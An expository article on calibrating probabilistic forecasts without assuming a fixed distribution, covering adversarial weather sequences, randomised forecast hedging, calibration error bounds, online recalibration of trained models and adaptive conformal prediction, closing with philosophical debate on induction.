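None of these tests can detect a pure concept shift. Every test result would be the same in worlds A and B, for example.

The programme's staff can find out whether the software is still calibrated from a hundred diagnoses, but not from even a million unlabelled scans. Suppose they follow up 100 people who got an output of 80%. If the software is still calibrated, about 80 of them will turn out to be ill, and rarely fewer than 72 or more than 88. If the true rate is 50%, about 50 will be ill.

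## Can forecasts be calibrated without assuming a shared distribution?

If the screening programme's staff received a diagnosis after every scan, they could correct the retina software case by case. Weather forecasters work like this, because they know whether it rained today before they forecast tomorrow's weather. Researchers call this online or sequential forecasting.

With such feedback, a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes, even if no two days have the same distribution. But the forecaster has to choose forecasts partly at random, and the forecasts may contain no information about the weather.

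### Weather that defeats any fixed rule

In 1982, Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated. He also wondered whether some prior might actually be calibrated on every possible sequence, which he thought doubtful but not impossible. Oakes ruled this out in a 1985 note, *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*.

Oakes makes each day's true chance of rain depend on the forecast x. If x is at most 50%, the true chance is x + 50%. If x is higher, the true chance is 100% − x. So it rains on 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and on 20% of the days with a forecast of 80%. No forecast equals the true chance, so the forecaster's prior is miscalibrated in this world. For every other prior, a similar world exists in which that prior is miscalibrated.

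A simpler adversary, which Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, mention in a footnote, uses no chance at all. Like Player 2 in Belot's game, it sends rain when the forecast is below 50% and dry weather otherwise. Suppose Ben forecasts rain with the rule he used for coins, (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r rainy days in n:

| Day | Rainy days so far | Forecast | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
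| 1 | 0 of 0 | 50% | Dry |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 33% | Rain |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 50% | Dry |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 40% | Rain |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 50% | Dry |
| 6 | 2 of 5 | 43% | Rain |

Every forecast is off by at least 0.5, and each forecast value is always followed by the same weather, so the ECE is at least 0.5. The weather in the table alternates, so Ben could have predicted it perfectly, but the adversary would have produced different weather if Ben had switched to predicting alternation.

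Outcomes can depend on forecasts even when nobody is trying to make the forecasts wrong. If an app forecasts a high probability of congestion on a road, drivers may avoid the road and keep it clear.

Any fixed rule for learning from past outcomes is miscalibrated on some sequence. Dawid's reply to Oakes reflects this result in its title, *The Impossibility of Inductive Inference*.

### How randomising helps

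In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster can stay calibrated against this adversary by choosing his forecasts at random. The adversary may know his method and his whole record, but it must choose the weather before it sees which forecast was drawn. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that journals repeatedly rejected the paper on the ground that the result "cannot be true". The paper appeared seven years after the first technical report.

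Suppose the forecaster tosses a fair coin each evening to choose between 45% and 55%. The adversary wants rain on the 45% days and dry weather on the 55% days, but it can't tell in advance which days are which, so in the long run it rains about equally often after both forecasts. If that frequency is near 50%, each forecast is only about 5 points off. If it isn't, the forecaster can see this in the record and move to other numbers.

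Hart's proof starts with an easier game, in which the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy. He then knows each day's chance of rain and can announce it, rounded to one of N evenly spaced values. This leaves two sources of error. Rounding moves a forecast by at most 1/(2N). Chance also makes the frequency of rain differ from its probability. If each value comes up on about T/N of the T days, the typical difference is at most

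½ × √(N/T),

which equals 1/(2N) when T = N³. After N³ days, the expected calibration error is therefore at most 1/N.

In the real game the forecaster doesn't know the adversary's strategy. Having a good reply to each strategy doesn't usually mean having one reply that works against all of them. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, it does in finite games between two players who may randomise, so a single randomised method keeps the expected error at or below 1/N against every adversary. By this bound, an error of 10% takes 1,000 days, and an error of 1% takes a million days, or more than 2,700 years of daily forecasts.

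#### A method that a forecaster could follow

The minimax proof shows that a method exists but doesn't construct it. Foster and Hart give a simple method, which they call forecast hedging. For each possible forecast, the forecaster records a surplus, which is the number of rainy days among the days given that forecast minus the number the forecast implied.

Suppose he has forecast 40% on 20 days and it rained on 10 of them, two more than the expected 8. He has also forecast 50% on 20 days, and it rained on 9, one fewer than the expected 10. The surpluses are +2 and −1. He now announces 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3, because these probabilities make the surpluses cancel:

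1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0.

Rain would add to the surplus at 40% but reduce the deficit at 50%, and dry weather would do the reverse. Foster and Hart track the sum of the squared surpluses. To a first approximation, the expected rise in this sum is 0.13 whether or not it rains, so the adversary gains nothing from either choice. If the forecaster had simply announced 40% and it had rained, the sum would have risen by 2.4. A refined version of the method reduces the long-run error to half the distance between neighbouring forecasts, the smallest error anyone can guarantee with such a list of forecasts.

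The two candidate forecasts are always adjacent values. Dean Foster had already published a method with this property in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, where he remarks that the randomisation "only hides the last digit of the forecast".

A forecaster who hedges chooses each forecast so that its error tends to offset earlier ones. Dawid had pointed out that a forecaster can't correct his record this way and remain coherent, so a hedged forecast isn't a Bayesian's degree of belief. But it doesn't depend on having the right prior.

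#### Doing without the random draw

Ordinary calibration treats 49.9% and 50.1% as different forecasts. If a forecaster alternates between them and it rains after every 49.9% forecast but never after a 50.1% forecast, the expected calibration error (ECE) is about 0.5, even though it rains half the time.

Foster and Hart define continuous calibration, which pools nearby forecasts gradually, and prove that a forecaster can achieve it without randomising, even if the outcome depends on the announced forecast, as on the congested road. Whether this weaker property is enough depends on how people use the forecasts. A traveller who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is 50% or more would be wrong every day in the example. If her chance of taking it rose steadily from zero at a forecast of 45% to one at 55%, she would be wrong about half the time, as she would be if a fair coin decided the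 weather.

In another method, from *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022), the forecaster announces a narrow interval, such as 49% to 51%, and whichever end turns out closer to the outcome goes on his record. This small allowance also makes randomisation unnecessary.

### How fast can the error fall?

Researchers usually add up the surpluses and deficits over all T days instead of averaging them. Foster and Vohra's bound on this total grows in proportion to T^(2/3), and nobody improved it for more than two decades. *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) then lowered the exponent by a small, unspecified amount. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, October 2026) gave the first explicit value for the lower exponent, about 0.6629.

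These improvements rely on deliberately wrong forecasts. Suppose it has rained on more than 60% of the days with a forecast of 60%, and the forecaster knows that today's chance of rain is 50%. If he forecasts 60% anyway, he can expect today to reduce the surplus of rainy days. More generally, he can reduce a surplus by giving the same forecast on days when the chance of rain is lower than the forecast, and a deficit by giving it on days when the chance is higher.

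Dagan and colleagues study this as a game on a row of cells, each standing for a possible forecast. Plus and minus signs mark surpluses and deficits. One player points to an empty cell. The other may erase minus signs to its left and plus signs to its right, and must then put a sign in the cell. The fewer signs the second player can leave, the lower the calibration error a forecaster can guarantee. As in Hart's proof, the argument first assumes that the forecaster knows each day's chance of rain, then uses the minimax theorem to remove that assumption. That step doesn't produce a practical algorithm, but *Efficient Sequential Calibration* (2026) gives one that also improves on the T^(2/3) rate.

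The table shows what these exponents would mean over a million days if the constant factors, which can be large, were all 1.

| Bound | Total error | Average error per day |
|---|---|---|
| Foster and Vohra's guarantee | T^(2/3) | 1.00% |
| Dai and Fishelson's guarantee | T^0.6629 | 0.95% |
| Dagan and colleagues' limit, which no method can beat | T^0.5439 | 0.18% |
| Smooth calibration, guarantee and limit | T^(1/2) | 0.10% |

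Błasiok and colleagues used smooth calibration error to relate calibration to the training loss. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) settles the rate for this error by proving that no method can do better than √T. For ordinary calibration, the best possible exponent is still unknown.

### Correcting a trained model as outcomes arrive

A forecaster who hedges uses only his own record and ignores evidence such as the sky or a scan. Volodymyr Kuleshov and Stefano Ermon combined hedging with a trained model in *Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary* (2017). They divide the model's outputs into intervals and run a separate online forecaster for each one. When the retina software gives a scan 80%, the forecaster for that interval outputs the final probability and is later updated with the diagnosis. If half of the patients in that interval are ill, its probabilities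 settle near 50%, and they shift if the population changes again.

Kuleshov and Ermon also show that the corrected forecasts do almost no worse than the model's own under a proper loss such as the Brier score, so the correction calibrates the model's outputs while keeping the information in them.

Foster and Hart later proved a stronger result, which they call calibeating. Hart describes it as a guarantee to beat another forecast's Brier score by that forecast's entire calibration loss. For the scans given 80% in the screening programme, calibeating would lower the long-run squared error from 0.34 to about 0.25 or less.

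### Prediction sets that widen after a miss

Conformal prediction replaces the probability with a set of possible answers. Suppose an image classifier has 99 held-out photographs with known labels. Each photograph's score is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class, and the 90th smallest score is 0.6. For a new photograph, the set contains every class with a score of at most 0.6, which means a probability of at least 0.4. If the classifier gives "cat" 0.50, "dog" 0.45 and "toad" 0.05, the set is "cat or dog".

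If the 100 photographs are exchangeable, the new one's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ties aside). It is among the lowest 90 with probability 90%, so the set contains the correct class with probability 90%, however poor the classifier is. After a shift, the new scores may tend to be higher than the old ones, and this argument fails.

In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès let the cut-off respond to mistakes. Let α be the miss rate that the user wants and α_t the setting for case t. After each outcome, the method updates the setting:

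α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (α − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 if the correct answer was outside the set and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A lower setting gives larger sets. With α = 10% and γ = 0.05, three cases might go as follows:

| Case | Setting | Correct answer | Next setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | Outside the set | 10.0% + 0.05 × (10% − 100%) = 5.5% |
| 2 | 5.5% | Inside | 5.5% + 0.05 × 10% = 6.0% |
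| 3 | 6.0% | Inside | 6.0% + 0.05 × 10% = 6.5% |

After the first miss, the cut-off moves from the 90th smallest of the 99 scores to the 95th. Each miss lowers the setting by 4.5 points and each success raises it by 0.5, so nine successes balance one miss.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Over T cases,

average miss rate − α = (α_1 − α_(T+1)) / (γT).

The setting can't drift far. If it drops below zero, the method includes every possible answer and can't miss, so the setting rises. If it goes above one, the set is empty and the method always misses, so the setting falls. In this example, the average miss rate after T cases is therefore within 19/T of the target, or 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 cases. This bound holds no matter where the cases come from. A smaller γ gives steadier sets but a weaker bound.

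Gibbs and Candès tried the method on the daily volatility of four companies' shares, with a target of 90% coverage. Over windows of about two years, the adaptive sets' coverage stayed close to 90%, while coverage with a fixed α was sometimes far from it. Share prices test the method's main purpose well, because markets alternate between calm and turbulent periods. They also suit the method, because each day's outcome is known the same evening.

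### What the guarantees leave out

All these methods need outcomes promptly. If diagnoses take three years, the screening programme makes three years of forecasts before the first correction, and every later correction is based on patients from three years earlier. A bank that has to wait to see whether loans default has the same problem.

The guarantees are also averages over time. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes adaptive conformal inference as having a weaker guarantee than ordinary conformal inference for this reason. Suppose a method is meant to miss on 10% of days, and it misses on 100 days out of 1,000. If 80 of those misses fall in the 160 days after a market crash, the method is wrong half the time during the period when its users most need it.

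A method can meet its coverage or calibration target without using the inputs. A conformal method that gives the full list of answers nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time has exactly 90% coverage. Similarly, a forecaster can be calibrated by always predicting the base rate. Foster and Hart (2023) point out that where it rains every other day, a forecast of 50% every day is as well calibrated as one that is always right.

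Since a forecaster can become calibrated by watching only his own record, good calibration is weak evidence that he knows anything about the weather. Foster and Hart apply this to well-known forecasters such as FiveThirtyEight, an American site that forecast elections and sports. Of 107,962 events to which it gave about a 10% chance, 9% happened. Foster and Hart suggest that such calibration shouldn't surprise anyone, though not that the forecasters consciously hedge. They note that people also judge these forecasters by Brier scores, which do reward knowledge.

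Calibration over time is still useful to people who act on someone else's forecasts. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose old sales forecasts were uncalibrated, so the purchasing team had learned to buy more than was forecast. When a more accurate and calibrated neural network replaced the old model, the retailer lost money until the team stopped buying extra. If both models had been calibrated, the team could have used the same purchasing rule for both.

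### Must the future resemble the past?

Philosophers since David Hume have asked what justifies inferring future events from past ones. Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni used statistical learning theory to give a partial answer in their book *Reliable Reasoning* (2007), which they discuss with critics in Abstracta's *Special Issue III* (2009). They assume that one unknown probability distribution produces both the data and the new cases. Whatever that distribution is, the rule with the fewest errors on enough data will probably do almost as well on new cases as the best rule available.

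This holds only if the collection of available rules is limited. The VC dimension measures the collection's size as the largest number of cases for which, however they are labelled, some rule in the collection fits the labels. If the VC dimension is infinite, the rules can fit any data, so a good fit is no evidence that a rule will work on new cases.

The statistician Glenn Shafer objects that a fixed distribution is a very special assumption. He quotes a 1703 letter in which Leibniz warned Jacob Bernoulli that new diseases may appear, so no number of past deaths sets limits on future ones. Shafer adds that the datasets used to compare learning methods generally fail tests of exchangeability, and that researchers routinely shuffle them before the comparison. Shuffling spreads old and new cases over both the training and test data, so the test measures how well a method works when the two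 share a distribution, but not how well it would have predicted later cases from earlier ones.

Shafer thinks the crucial question is whether prediction happens online. With Vladimir Vovk and Akimichi Takemura, he developed defensive forecasting, which represents a statistical test as a gambler betting at the forecaster's odds. If the forecast is p, the gambler stakes an amount S(p) on rain and gains S(p) × (1 − p) if it rains, or loses S(p) × p if it doesn't. A negative stake is a bet against rain. Suppose the forecaster knows the function S and S has no jumps. If S(p) is zero for some p, he announces that p. If the stake is always positive, he announces 100%, and if it is always negative, he announces 0%. The gambler can't win in any of these cases, so the forecaster passes the test whether or not it rains.

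Harman and Kulkarni replied that a fixed distribution is reasonable for some real tasks, such as reading handwritten postal codes, and that the theory works well enough if conditions change slowly. They also denied that the theory was meant to cover all inductive reasoning. They called the game-theoretic results surprising and agreed that these results don't assume a fixed distribution.

The online results still don't justify a belief about tomorrow. Foster and Hart say that "backcasting" would be a better name for hedging than forecasting, because it protects the past record without predicting anything. Even after 1,000 calibrated days, an adversary may already have chosen a dry day when the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain. A traveller who takes an umbrella because of that one forecast must assume that tomorrow is like the other days with a 70% forecast.

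Someone who follows the same rule every day needs to assume less. If she takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 70%, and the forecasts turn out to be calibrated, then it rains on at least about 70% of the days when she carries it. This holds no matter how the climate changes, but only over the whole series of days.

*Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (Dawid, 1985) sets a stricter test, which requires calibration on every subset of days that a computable rule could select in advance. The forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day where it rains every other day fails, because it rains on all or none of the odd-numbered days. Dawid proves that any two forecasters who pass must agree in the long run, so one can treat their shared forecasts as objective probabilities relative to the information they use. But no computable forecasting rule passes on every sequence.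 If the adversary sends rain only after forecasts below 50%, a computable rule can use the forecasts to select days on which they are miscalibrated.

Some decisions have to be made without a sequence of past outcomes to learn from. Shafer's example is a juror, who gets no feedback between verdicts and hears each lawyer compare the case with a different set of earlier cases. A network also gets no feedback if engineers train it once and then install it where nobody reports the outcomes. Its users can't rely on online methods, so they have to assume some link between the training data and the new cases.
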